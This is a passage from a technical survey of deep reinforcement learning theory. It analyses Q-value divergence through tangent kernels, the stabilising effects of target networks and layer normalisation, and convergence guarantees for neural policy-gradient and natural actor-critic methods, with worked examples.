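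At γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies the projection error by 30,000. Xu and Gu fix the radius of the ball at order 1/√m in a parametrisation whose gradients have norm of order √m, so training can change the output by at most a constant, however wide the network is. If rewards are near 1 at every step, the true values are near 100, and most of the gap between them and the network's initial output ends up in the projection error.

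*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) objects that one of the error terms grows with T, so the theorem gives no number of updates that guarantees a chosen accuracy. This is right at a fixed width, but the paper quotes the term without its factor m^(−1/6). The term also grows only like √log T, so going from a million updates to a trillion multiplies it by about 1.4, and a network about 8 times as wide offsets that. Choosing the width together with T therefore does guarantee a chosen accuracy, as long as the data condition holds.

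### How one update changes every Q-value

When the data condition fails, as it usually will, a first-order expansion can still show what training does. Let ρ(x) be the share of the data at state–action pair x, and let F be the Bellman operator with the maximum. The expected change in the weights is

ΔW = η Σ_x ρ(x) [(FQ)(x) − Q(x)] ∇Q(x)

To first order, the Q-value at any pair y changes by ∇Q(y)·ΔW, which gives

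ΔQ(y) ≈ η Σ_x Θ(y,x) ρ(x) [(FQ)(x) − Q(x)]

An update changes the Q-values by the step size times the kernel Θ, the data weights ρ and the Bellman error. Θ is evaluated at the current network weights and, in the linearised regime, stays close to its initial value. Bootstrapping enters through the Bellman error, off-policy data through ρ and function approximation through Θ. In a tabular method, Θ(y,x) is zero unless x = y, so an update at one state-action pair does not change the values of the others.

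If the greedy actions stay the same for a while, FQ equals R + γPQ, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between pairs. The difference between two value estimates is then multiplied at each step by I + ηM, with

M = ΘD(γP − I)

where D is the diagonal matrix of data frequencies and I the identity. If every eigenvalue of M has a negative real part, small steps shrink all differences. If one has a positive real part, some difference grows, however small the step size.

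The earlier example with two alternating states, zero rewards and features 1 and 2 gives the kernel entries Θ(1,1) = 1, Θ(1,2) = 2 and Θ(2,2) = 4. With a fraction p of the data on state 1 and γ = 0.9, the eigenvalues of M are 0 and 3p − 2.2. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of values that one weight cannot represent. The other eigenvalue is positive when p exceeds 73%, the threshold found earlier.

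Adding a feature that is 0 at state 1 and 1 at state 2 lets the weights represent every value function. Θ(2,2) rises to 5. The product of the eigenvalues is positive and their sum is 4p − 3.2, so training still diverges, but now when p exceeds 80%.

In both cases the problem is that Θ(1,2) is much larger than Θ(1,1), so correcting the value of state 1 moves the value of state 2, which supplies state 1's target, by twice as much. If the two states had tangent features of equal length, as in the wide two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1, Θ(1,2) could not exceed Θ(1,1), and no value of p would make this example diverge.

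In larger problems, the estimates can diverge even when all tangent features have the same length. Suppose the data cover two states whose tangent features have length 1 and lie 20 degrees apart. Their successors, which are missing from the data, also have features of length 1, one pointing along the difference between the first two features and the other in the opposite direction. An update that widens the gap between the two data states' values by 1 widens the gap between their successors' values by 5.8, so with γ = 0.9 the estimates diverge.

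Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the first-order update and asked when it shrinks the largest error over all pairs. This requires a small step, ηΘ(x,x)ρ(x) < 1, and also, for every pair x,

(1+γ) Σ_{y≠x} |Θ(x,y)| ρ(y) < (1−γ) Θ(x,x) ρ(x)

The right side measures how much an update at x reduces the error there, and the left side is the most that updates at other pairs can add to it. Achiam and colleagues state this inequality with ≤, but when the two sides are equal, the error is only guaranteed not to grow.

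With γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs must be less than 1/199 of the pair's own. For two equally frequent inputs to a wide two-layer ReLU network, the angle between the inputs must be within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and say that it may not explain why linear TD learning works. It is also stricter than the eigenvalue test: the two-state example with one weight never satisfies it, although training converges there when p is below 73%. However, the condition covers the maximum and allows the kernel to change. Every update leaves Q* unchanged, so the estimates converge to it as long as each step shrinks the error by at least some fixed factor.

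Achiam and colleagues derive four failure modes from this analysis. The step may be too large for the first-order expansion to apply, or small enough for the expansion but still large enough to overshoot. The kernel may spread corrections too widely. The data may also lack some state-action pairs, whose values then change only through corrections to other pairs. These failures can reinforce each other. If a correction raises the values of missing pairs, the targets that depend on them rise too, and the next corrections raise the missing pairs' values further.

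They also computed the kernel for freshly initialised networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, using 1,000 state–action pairs from each of three simulated robots. In deeper networks, updating one pair's value changed the values of other pairs more, relative to the change in its own value, while width had no clear effect. ReLU networks changed the updated pair's value the most and spread the change most widely to other pairs. Networks with sine activations also changed the updated pair's value by a large amount, but spread little of the change to other pairs.

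PreQN is designed to cancel the effect that updating one Q-value has on the others in the same batch. It solves a linear system for adjusted TD errors, so that each Q-value moves in proportion to its own error. Without target networks, PreQN compared favourably with two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, on five robot control tasks, although it was worse on the Hopper robot.

Despite the cancellation, PreQN occasionally diverged with ReLU activations. A lower learning rate prevented this but reduced performance. The kernel measurements also predicted how closely TD3's updates would follow their targets, but not how well TD3 would perform. TD3 with sine activations followed its targets more closely than TD3 with ReLU but generally scored lower, though Achiam and colleagues had not retuned the settings.

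### Predicting blow-up in offline training

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed data set and never collects more. The greedy next action is then often missing from the data, and no later experience corrects its value. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, applied the first-order dynamics to this setting. Let X be the state–action pairs in the data, and X′ the next states paired with their greedy actions. For small steps and stable greedy actions, each update multiplies the vector of TD errors by I + ηA, where

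A = γΘ(X′,X) − Θ(X,X)

The first term measures how far a correction at the data moves the targets, and the second measures how far it moves the estimates. If the targets move further than the estimates, the TD errors grow, a process Yue and colleagues call self-excitation. With a single data point at state 1 of the two-state example, A is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, the growth rate found earlier.

Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of A to detect divergence. The theorem behind this assumes that after some point in training the greedy actions stop changing and the kernel keeps its shape, though its overall size may grow. They observed both in all their environments with three-layer networks of ordinary width, but they cannot explain why. The greedy actions moved to the edge of the allowed range.

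The prediction goes beyond the linearised regime because it includes the growth of the kernel. If all the weights of an H-layer ReLU network grow by a factor c, its output grows by c^H and its kernel by c^(2H−2), ignoring constant terms inside the neurons. With a fixed kernel, the Q-values would grow exponentially. Because the kernel grows with them, they grow faster than that and become infinite after a finite number of steps. For two layers, the inverse of the Q-value decreases linearly to zero.

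In one run, Yue and colleagues fitted this line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's values and weights stopped being valid numbers. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, the theory predicts that Q-values grow like the number of steps to the power H. Three-layer networks showed the predicted cubic growth on D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets.

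They also varied the discount factor, which raises the first term of A, and counted a run as divergent if its estimates passed a million. The runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones that diverged. None of these tests used a target network or a constraint on the policy. The theory does not cover online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel.

The analysis suggests changing the kernel, since the data are fixed. Far from the origin, a ReLU network is nearly linear in its input, so its tangent features keep growing with distance. In a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons and two inputs, a correction at (0.1, 0.2) moved the value at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the value at (0.1, 0.2). Layer normalisation rescales each layer's activations to a fixed mean and variance, separately for every input. With layer normalisation, the effect of a correction peaked at the corrected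 point and faded with distance.

Yue and colleagues compared remedies on data from a simulated walking robot. Layer normalisation kept the eigenvalue low and the Q-values stable, and weight normalisation helped less. Dropout and weight decay, two common regularisers, had little effect. With batch normalisation, the eigenvalue started low but later rose, and the Q-values oscillated. Their theoretical explanation in the main text is weaker than this evidence because it bounds the eigenvalue by the overall size of A. That size is never negative, so the bound limits the speed of growth but cannot prove stability.

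Performance improved most where the data were poor. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated ant has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Adding layer normalisation to an existing method, Diff-QL, raised its average score over six mazes from 29.6 to 80.8, compared with 77.2 for the best of the other four methods. These scores average the last ten checkpoints over ten random seeds. The best scores reached during training were 75.4 without layer normalisation and 87.4 with it, so most of the improvement came from avoiding collapse late in training.

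They also trained on random 1% samples of nine robot data sets. Layer normalisation raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. On the full data sets it made little difference.

### Target networks

A target network holds the targets fixed for k steps at a time, so updates during those steps don't shift their own targets. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) notes that the update is then ordinary least-squares regression. This leaves open what happens from one refresh to the next.

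With the single weight of the two-state example and γ = 0.9, k steps followed by a refresh multiply the weight by

q^k + (1 − q^k) × 1.8/(4 − 3p), where q = 1 − η(4 − 3p)

If the step size is small enough to keep q between 0 and 1, this factor is below 1 exactly when p is below 73%. The threshold is the same for every k, so a target network does not change it here. If all the data are on state 1 and k is large, each refresh multiplies the weight by 1.8.

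Van der Werf and colleagues treat each sampled update as a random map on the weights and derive a general condition of this kind. Training converges to a neighbourhood of the fixed point if the update's sensitivity to the frozen target is smaller than the amount by which it contracts when the target is held still. Sampling noise tightens the condition slightly. The condition does not depend on k. A larger k shrinks the error more per refresh but does not lower the bound on the error left by sampling noise. Simulations of a two-state problem with k between 1 and 5 reproduced the predicted rate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for nonlinear networks van der Werf and colleagues assume it without showing that it holds.

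Outside that condition, convergence can depend on k. In the version of the two-state example with two features, 90% of the data on state 1 and η = 0.1, the estimates grow by about 3.5% per step without a target network. They still grow by about 8% per refresh when the target network is refreshed every 10 steps, but shrink by about 15% per refresh when it is refreshed every 100 steps. For very large k, the regression fits the targets exactly, so each refresh applies the Bellman operator itself and multiplies the error by γ, regardless of the data frequencies.

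Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, explain when such a gain is possible. They treat each block of k steps as one update of the target weights and study that update's derivative. If the step sizes decay to zero while k stays fixed, target networks do not help, because k tiny steps amount to one TD step k times as long. In the example, training diverges again with η = 0.001 and k = 100. With a constant step size, as in most deep reinforcement learning, the regression can make progress between refreshes. They prove that suitable values of η and k then exist even for off-policy data and nonlinear networks, provided that training includes a form of ℓ2 regularisation that leaves the fixed points unchanged.

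The example also needed its second feature so that the regression could fit every target. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that combining a target network with more features than data points gives convergence under a weaker condition on the data, and notes that neither alone gives this guarantee. The condition holds for expected updates over all state–action pairs, and for complete trajectories from tasks that end. The combination also converges on Baird's counterexample. Che and colleagues study linear models, but the result is relevant to wide networks in the linearised regime, which also have more features than data points.

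The requirement for complete trajectories has a simple explanation. If the regression fits its targets exactly, the values at the data change from one refresh to the next through the matrix

γΘ(X′,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹

If every next pair also appears in the data, this matrix selects the next pair's value and multiplies it by γ, so the errors shrink. If a next pair is missing, the kernel extrapolates its value. With data only at state 1, the matrix is the single number 0.9 × 2/1 = 1.8, and the estimates diverge however many features the model has. In offline Q-learning the greedy next action is often missing, so target networks and width do not fully solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the related point that target networks change how training proceeds but not where it ends up, and cannot fix a projected Bellman operator that fails to contract.

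Layer normalisation acts directly on the extrapolation, and in some settings it can replace the target network. When Yue and colleagues trained SAC online on two simulated robots without a target network, its scores stayed near zero, and adding layer normalisation restored the performance of the standard version. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses how layer normalisation and ℓ2 regularisation stabilise TD methods, and uses both in PQN, a Q-learning algorithm with no target network and no large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of a game in parallel, while the traditional pipeline runs one. On Atari games PQN was 50 times as fast as that pipeline and used 26 GB less memory.

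### Closed-form training and exploration

With frozen targets and an infinitely wide network, the first-order dynamics have an exact solution. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, work it out for training on a sequence of batches. They prove that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit even though the batches and targets change. While the network trains on a batch X for a time t, the Q-function moves from Q₀ to

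Q(x) = Q₀(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ (e^(−tΘ(X,X)) − I) (Q₀(X) − Y)

where Y holds the frozen targets. At t = 0 the middle bracket is zero and nothing has changed. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the values on the batch reach their targets exactly. Values elsewhere move by an amount that the kernel determines. The next batch starts from the result. The formula describes training between refreshes, and on its own does not show that repeated refreshes converge. That still depends on how the kernel extrapolates to next pairs outside the data.

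They tested the formula in place of a trained network on a small deterministic grid world, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra rewards for the intermediate steps. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then fell back to near zero.

A separate experiment used the formula to choose new data. An optimisation solver searched the possible state–action pairs for the one with the highest or lowest predicted value, and the pair was added to the training data if the prediction was badly wrong. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, the solver raised the average score of a deep Q-network from 0 to 0.10, and that of a variant with a softmax in place of the maximum from 0.74 to 1.02, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22. The result is stronger evidence about exploration than about the accuracy of the kernel, and it comes from one small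 environment. The solver also needs a description of the possible states as a set of constraints, which few environments provide.

Tangent features can also measure directly which parts of the problem the data have missed. The usual bonus for a pair x, which the agent adds to its estimated value to encourage exploration, is proportional to

√(φ(x)·Λ⁻¹φ(x))

where φ(x) is the tangent feature vector and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past data. In the wide two-layer ReLU network the square root starts at 0.71 for every input. After 100 visits to one input it falls to 0.10 there, but only to 0.67 for an input 60 degrees away, so the agent has a reason to go there. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Qiu and co-authors that explores without rewards, using kernel or neural estimates, and finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of samples that grows polynomially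 in 1/ε². Guarantees of this type typically assume a kernel version of Bellman completeness. That assumption limits the environments they cover, but it lets the agent collect the data that the convergence theorems for Q-learning take for granted.

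## Policy gradient with linearised networks

A learned critic generally biases the policy gradient. For policies with fixed features, one kind of critic removes this bias entirely. A wide actor network and a wide critic network can approximate this pairing, and the first convergence proofs for neural policy gradient methods rely on that approximation.

### Compatible features

A softmax-linear policy gives each action in state s the score θ·φ(s,a) and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)). The features φ are fixed and only θ changes. Differentiating the log-probability gives the features minus their average under the policy:

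∇log π(a|s) = φ(s,a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) φ(s,a′)

Write φ̄(s,a) for these centred features. Sutton and colleagues call a critic compatible with the policy if its gradient with respect to its own weights equals ∇log π. Here that means a linear critic w·φ̄(s,a). Suppose w minimises the mean-squared error against Q^π over the states and actions that the policy visits. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

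E[(Q^π(s,a) − w·φ̄(s,a)) φ̄(s,a)] = 0

Up to a constant factor, the left side is the error that this critic causes in the policy gradient, so the gradient is exact no matter how poorly the critic fits.

For example, suppose the agent makes a single decision among three actions worth 0, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them scores 0, θ and 2θ. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the centred features are −1, 0 and 1. The true gradient is (−1×0 + 0×3 + 1×1)/3 = 1/3. The best compatible critic has w = 1/2 and assigns the actions −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks the third action highest although the second is best. The gradient computed from these values is still (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3. A critic whose single feature is 1 for the first two actions and 0 for the third fits the values better, with a total squared error of 5.5 instead of 9.5, but it gives a gradient of −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

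Compatibility does not add any policies to the policy class. In this example, the middle action never has a probability above 1/3, whatever θ is. Gradient ascent with exact gradients stops at θ ≈ 0.60, where the policy earns 1.43 on average, while the best action earns 3. Sutton and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum.

### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the distance the weights move, which depends on how one happens to parametrise the policy. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, measures it by how much the action probabilities change. For small steps, the Fisher information matrix

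F = E[φ̄(s,a) φ̄(s,a)ᵀ]

supplies this measure, and the direction of steepest ascent becomes F⁻¹∇J, the natural gradient. The condition for the best compatible critic reads Fw = E[Q^π φ̄], and the right side is (1−γ)∇J. So w = (1−γ)F⁻¹∇J: up to a constant, the natural gradient is the critic's weight vector. In the three-action example F is 2/3, and (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 = w.

The actor can therefore skip the matrix inversion and add ηw to θ. This multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × its fitted advantage) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Kakade proves that an infinitely large step in this direction selects the greedy action under the fitted critic. In the example, that is the third action, which is worth 1, less than the 4/3 the uniform policy earns. The step size therefore has to be limited, even though the direction is good.

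The two gradients also weight states differently. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each state's contribution by how often the policy visits it. In Kakade's two-state example, the agent can stay or switch, and it initially spends 80% of its time in the less rewarding state. Because the agent visits that state more, gradient ascent learns to stay there faster than it learns to stay in the better state. The agent then visits the better state even less, and the share of time it spends there falls from 0.2 to 10⁻⁷ before the policy recovers. With a separate score for every state and action, the natural gradient cancels the visit frequencies, and in this example it reached the optimal policy about 10⁷ times as fast.

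Kakade also compared the ordinary and natural gradients on Tetris, using a softmax-linear policy whose features included column heights and the number of holes. Ordinary gradient ascent performed poorly, even with conjugate gradients, weight decay and other refinements. The natural gradient improved the policy greatly, and performance did not later decline as it did under greedy policy iteration with the same features. On a smaller board, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

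### The performance difference lemma

J is not a concave function of the weights, so a zero gradient does not imply an optimal policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the tool that the global convergence proofs use instead. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E[Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)]

where the expectation weights states by the discounted visits of π′ and actions by π′. To see why, follow π′ and add up γᵗ[R + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)] over time steps t. The values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus V^π at the start, and the average of each bracket is the advantage of the action taken.

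In the recycling robot example, suppose the robot waits for cans on a low battery instead of recharging. Waiting in the low state has advantage −1. Starting from a high battery, the new policy makes 2.5 discounted visits to the low state, so the lemma gives a loss of 2.5. Solving the Bellman equation directly gives the same loss, with the value of the high state falling from 12.5 to 10. The old policy recharges promptly, so using its visits instead would give a loss of only 0.83.

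Now let π′ be the optimal policy π*, and let ν* be its discounted state distribution:

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_ν* [Σ_a Q^π(s,a) (π*(a|s) − π(a|s))]

For a concave function, the gap to the maximum is at most the gradient times the distance to the maximiser. Here Q^π takes the place of the gradient, and the relation is an equality. The weights ν* stay the same throughout training, so progress from successive updates adds up. Wang and colleagues call this property one-point convexity, and it has the same role here as one-point monotonicity has in the analysis of TD learning.

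To turn it into a rate, consider updates with exact Q-values, so that π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) exp(ηQ_k(s,a)). Let D_k be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_k to π*, that is, the average of log(π*/π_k) under π*, also averaged over ν*. If the Q-values span a range of at most q, a short calculation gives

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ η(1−γ)[J(π*) − J(π_k)] − η²q²/8

Each update moves the policy closer to the optimal one in proportion to how far it still falls short in reward. A uniform starting policy has D₁ ≤ log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and D can't fall below zero. Summing over K updates therefore bounds the average gap by

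(1/(1−γ)) × [log|A|/(ηK) + ηq²/8]

which is of order 1/√K for η = 1/√K. This is also the core of the mirror-descent analysis of proximal policy optimisation. With softmax-linear policies, suitable step sizes make the convergence linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update, as Yuan, Du and colleagues, in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies*, prove.

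### Two networks from the same initial weights

Wang and colleagues extend this argument to the two-layer ReLU network. The actor's scores are τf(s,a;θ), and the critic Q(s,a;ω) has the same architecture as f. Both networks start from the same random weights W(0) with the same output signs and stay within distance B of W(0).

The gradient of the log-policy is τ times the actor's centred gradient features, while the critic's features come from its own weights ω. When m is large, both sets of features stay close to the tangent features at W(0), so the critic is approximately compatible with the actor. This would fail if the two networks were initialised independently, even though their tangent kernels would be nearly the same, because compatibility compares features weight by weight and neuron r in one network would be unrelated to neuron r in the other.

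Each of the K policy updates begins by training a new critic from W(0) with T steps of neural TD learning. The algorithm then draws N state–action pairs from the policy's discounted visit distribution and uses them to estimate the policy gradient. It can sample from this distribution by resetting the agent to a starting state with probability 1−γ at every step.

The plain version takes a gradient step of size 1/√K with τ = 1 and projects θ back onto the ball. The natural version needs F⁻¹, but at m = 10,000 and d = 10 the matrix has 10¹⁰ entries and may not be invertible. Instead, it looks for the vector α in the ball that best satisfies Fα = τ∇J on the sample. It then updates

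τ′ = τ + η and τ′θ′ = τθ + ηα

If the critic were exactly compatible, α = ω would solve the equation, and the scores τf would rise by η times the critic's estimate, as in the exact argument above. With τ starting at 0, θ is the average of the vectors α found so far, so it stays in the ball without a projection. Meanwhile, τ grows to √K.

### Where plain policy gradient stops

A policy at the edge of the ball can have a nonzero gradient that points outwards. The theorem for the plain version therefore measures ρ, the displacement after one exact, projected gradient step, divided by the step size. It is zero exactly at the stationary points. Wang and colleagues prove that the smallest expected ‖ρ‖² over the K updates is at most

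(8/√K) E[J(final) − J(initial)] + 8σ²/N + O(√K (B^(5/2) m^(−1/4) + B^(9/4) m^(−1/8)))

where σ² measures the noise in a sampled gradient. The proof assumes that the policy gradient is a Lipschitz function of θ, so that a small step cannot change it abruptly. It also assumes that the discounted visit distribution is not too different from the long-run distribution on which the critic trains.

If m is of order K⁸B¹⁸ and N is of order √K, every term in the bound is of order 1/√K. This rate is for the squared length of ρ, so halving the length takes 16 times as many updates. If B and all constants are 1, 100 updates require 10¹⁶ neurons.

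Most of that width comes from one loose step. The proof bounds the product of the critic's gradient error and the weight movement by replacing the movement with the largest value the ball allows. Dividing this value by the step size produces the factor √K. Using 2uv ≤ 2u² + v²/2 instead lets the proof's progress term absorb the movement. This removes the factor √K, so a width of order K²B¹⁰ is enough, or 10⁴ neurons for K = 100 with the same constants.

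How good is the stationary point? Let σ_π and σ* be the discounted distributions over state–action pairs for the policy reached and for the optimal policy, and let A be the advantage function of the policy reached. The performance difference lemma gives

(1−γ)[J(π*) − J(π)] = E_π[(σ*/σ_π) A]

At a stationary point inside the ball, the advantages are uncorrelated with every feature. If the ratio σ*/σ_π were a linear combination of features, the gap to the optimal policy would therefore be zero. Adding a function of the state alone to the ratio does not affect this argument, because advantages average to zero in every state. Wang and colleagues therefore bound the gap by 2q̄ times the distance between a shifted version of this ratio and the functions that the features can represent, where q̄ bounds the rewards.

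In the three-action example, the actions have probabilities 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54 at the stationary point. The ratio is 3.4 for the middle action and 0 for the others. The only available functions are a constant plus a multiple of (0, 1, 2), so none of them can peak at the middle action, and the gap is 1.57.

Wang and colleagues add that the gap is of order B^(3/2)m^(−1/4), and so vanishes with width, if the shifted ratio lies in the infinitely wide network's function class. But that condition can hardly ever hold in a wide network. With τ = 1 and weights confined to the ball, training can change the difference between two actions' scores by at most 2B, which for B = 1 multiplies their odds by at most e², about 7. The probability of an inferior action therefore does not shrink with width, and neither does the resulting loss. So if the policy still reaches states with inferior actions, the ratio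 must lie outside the class once m is large. Only the bound in terms of distance remains useful, and it does not determine how large that distance is in a given problem.

### The natural gradient and the optimum

The natural version avoids this limit because τ grows. Wang and colleagues scale all values by 1−γ, so rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1, and prove that

min_k E[J(π*) − J(π_k)] ≤ (log|A| + 9B² + M²)/((1−γ)√K) + errors/(1−γ)

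Here M² bounds the mean square of the network's largest initial output. The errors come from three sources: sampling noise, which falls as N^(−1/4); the mismatch between actor and critic features; and the critic's error, which neural TD learning keeps small if the width and T are large enough. The result requires neither representable density ratios nor the Lipschitz assumption.

The errors are of order 1/√K when m is of order K⁶B¹⁰, N of order K²B² and T at least of order m. If the constants and B equal 1, K = 100 requires 10¹² neurons, batches of 10,000 and at least 10¹² TD steps for every policy update. The sixth power comes from the linearisation error. One update changes the scores by about 1/√K, and the linearisation error in the scores must be smaller by a further factor of √K, or about 1/K. The policy multiplies its network's output, including this error, by τ, which grows to √K,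 so the network's own error must be of order K^(−3/2). Since that error falls only like m^(−1/4), the width must grow like K⁶.

A hundred updates would also achieve very little. Suppose γ = 0.99 and one action earns 1 more than another at a single step, with the same consequences afterwards. On the scaled values its advantage is 0.01. After 100 updates τ is 10, so its score is only 0.1 higher and the policy picks it 1.1 times as often as the other. Odds of 100 to 1 require τ = 460, or about 212,000 updates. The algorithm is this slow even with perfect critics, whether or not the bound is tight. The bound is looser still. With four actions and B = 1, it falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only after about 1.1 million updates, when K⁶ is about 10³⁶.

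### What the proofs take for granted

Both results assume realisability, meaning that Q^π lies in the infinitely wide network's function class for every policy π, not just those that training visits. A linear Markov decision process in the tangent features would have this property if the radius is large enough. Deterministic environments often lack it, because a policy that switches abruptly between two actions as the state varies will generally have a Q-function with a jump, and every function in the class is continuous. The assumption therefore restricts the environment, essentially to those whose transitions smooth out such jumps. The class is also centred on the network's random initial output, so whether it contains a given Q-function depends on the random draw.

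The natural-gradient theorem further assumes bounded concentrability coefficients. The main one is

(E_σ_k[(σ*/σ_k)²])^(1/2)

where σ_k is the distribution over state–action pairs under the k-th policy. It measures how much more often the optimal policy visits certain pairs than the current policy does. The lemma weights the critic's errors by the optimal policy's visits, but the critic learns from the current policy's data, and this coefficient converts one into the other. In a single state where the optimal policy always takes one action and the current policy takes it with probability p, the coefficient is 1/√p. It is 2 for a uniform choice among four actions and 100 once p has dropped to 0.0001.

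States can make the coefficient far larger than actions can. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A random policy needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. The theorem still covers this chain, but with a huge coefficient, and in practice no gradient estimate would contain any information about the goal. The assumption in effect takes exploration for granted. It also has to hold for all K policies that the algorithm produces, which nobody can check in advance.

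The guarantee covers the best of the K policies, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one that is. The proof also bounds the average gap over all K policies, so picking one at random gives the same guarantee in expectation. Neither guarantee applies to the last policy, which practitioners normally keep.

The restriction to the ball is less of a problem, since Wang and colleagues show that plain policy gradient converges at a similar rate without projecting the actor. Natural policy gradient, however, still keeps the search for α and the critic's training inside the ball.

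### Entropy regularisation

Çaycı, He and Srikant (2022), in *Finite-time analysis of entropy-regularized neural natural actor-critic algorithm*, remove part of the exploration assumption by changing the objective. They add λ times the entropy of the policy's action distribution to the reward at every step, which pays the agent for keeping its choices random. The actor's update becomes

θ − W(0) ← (1 − ηλ)(θ − W(0)) + ηu

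where u is the estimated natural gradient, clipped so that no neuron's part is longer than B/√m. The first term continually pulls the weights back towards their initial values. As a result no neuron ever moves further than B/(λ√m), and no projection of the actor is necessary. With the paired initialisation that Cayci and colleagues used for TD learning, the function class no longer depends on the random draw.

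Because the scores are bounded, every action has probability at least roughly exp(−2B/λ)/|A|, so the theorem requires a concentrability coefficient only for states. That coefficient is bounded if the starting distribution covers every state the optimal policy visits, which a designer can sometimes arrange.

| Result | Actor width | Critic width | Samples | Coverage needed | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
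| Wang and colleagues, natural gradient | 1/ε¹² | 1/ε¹² | 1/ε¹⁴ | states and actions | reward |
| Çaycı, He and Srikant | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ | states | reward plus entropy |
| Çaycı, He and Srikant | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | states and actions | reward |

The table gives orders of growth for a gap of ε, omitting logarithmic factors. The actor needs more neurons than the critic because a single set of tangent features has to fit the Q-functions of all the policies produced during training, whereas each critic fits only one. The proof therefore assumes a stronger form of realisability, in which the Q-functions of all policies in the class are combinations of one fixed, finite list of functions.

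The constants behind these exponents are enormous, though. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and λ = 0.1, values can reach 10, and representing them takes B of at least 20. The guaranteed minimum probability is then of order e^(−400), or about 10^(−174), and the number of actor samples grows with the fourth power of its inverse. Real policies would probably stay far less extreme than this worst case. A larger λ improves the constant but changes the problem, since the entropy bonus can already reach 0.14 per step at λ = 0.1 with four actions.

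For the unregularised objective in the last row, λ has to shrink with ε, and the printed constant still contains the inverse minimum probability. As printed, the bound would make the sample count exponential in 1/ε. The inverse minimum probability looks avoidable, because the stronger coverage condition bounds the same ratios directly.

### Compatible critics without wide networks

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear critic with compatible features, meaning the gradient of the log-policy at the actor's current weights. These features change whenever the actor does, unlike tangent features fixed at W(0). The actor can be any sufficiently smooth network and need not be wide or stay near its initial weights.

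The actor and critic also both update at every step of a single trajectory, rather than the critic starting afresh for each policy. This is closer to practice, but the critic must track a policy that keeps changing. The proof bounds how far the critic lags behind in terms of the size of the policy gradient, which shrinks as training proceeds, whereas earlier analyses used a constant. One-step TD learning would settle at the projected fixed point, which is not the least-squares fit that compatibility requires. The method instead uses targets that add up k steps of reward, and the difference shrinks exponentially in k.

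The plain version needs about 1/ε² samples to bring the average squared gradient down to ε, with no remaining error from the critic. The natural version needs about 1/ε³ samples to bring the gap from the optimal reward down to ε plus a term of order √ε_actor. Here ε_actor is the largest mean-squared error, over all actor weights, of the best compatible fit to the advantages. In the three-action example it is at least 1.39, the error at θ = 0. The corresponding term vanishes for wide networks under the realisability assumption, but it remains for compatible critics, which do not need that assumption.

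They still need to bound how much more often the optimal policy visits any state–action pair than any policy in the class does. They also assume that the average of φ̄φ̄ᵀ has no zero eigenvalue. A network with more weights than state–action pairs violates this assumption, and they suggest a regulariser to avoid the problem.

Sample counts in this literature are not always comparable. For the 2019 natural-gradient result, Wang, Wang and colleagues list 1/ε⁶, while Çaycı, He and Srikant list 1/ε¹⁴. The smaller figure matches the actor's samples alone, which come in K batches of order K², with K of order 1/ε². The critic needs at least K⁶ samples for each of the K updates, and including them gives 1/ε¹⁴.

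*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) describes how the number of samples needed to reach a stationary point fell from 1/ε^2.5, in an analysis where the actor learns on a slower schedule than the critic, to 1/ε², when both use step sizes of the same order. Both counts are much smaller than those in the table, but reaching a stationary point is a much weaker result than reaching a near-optimal policy.

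## Proximal policy optimisation and actor–critic loops

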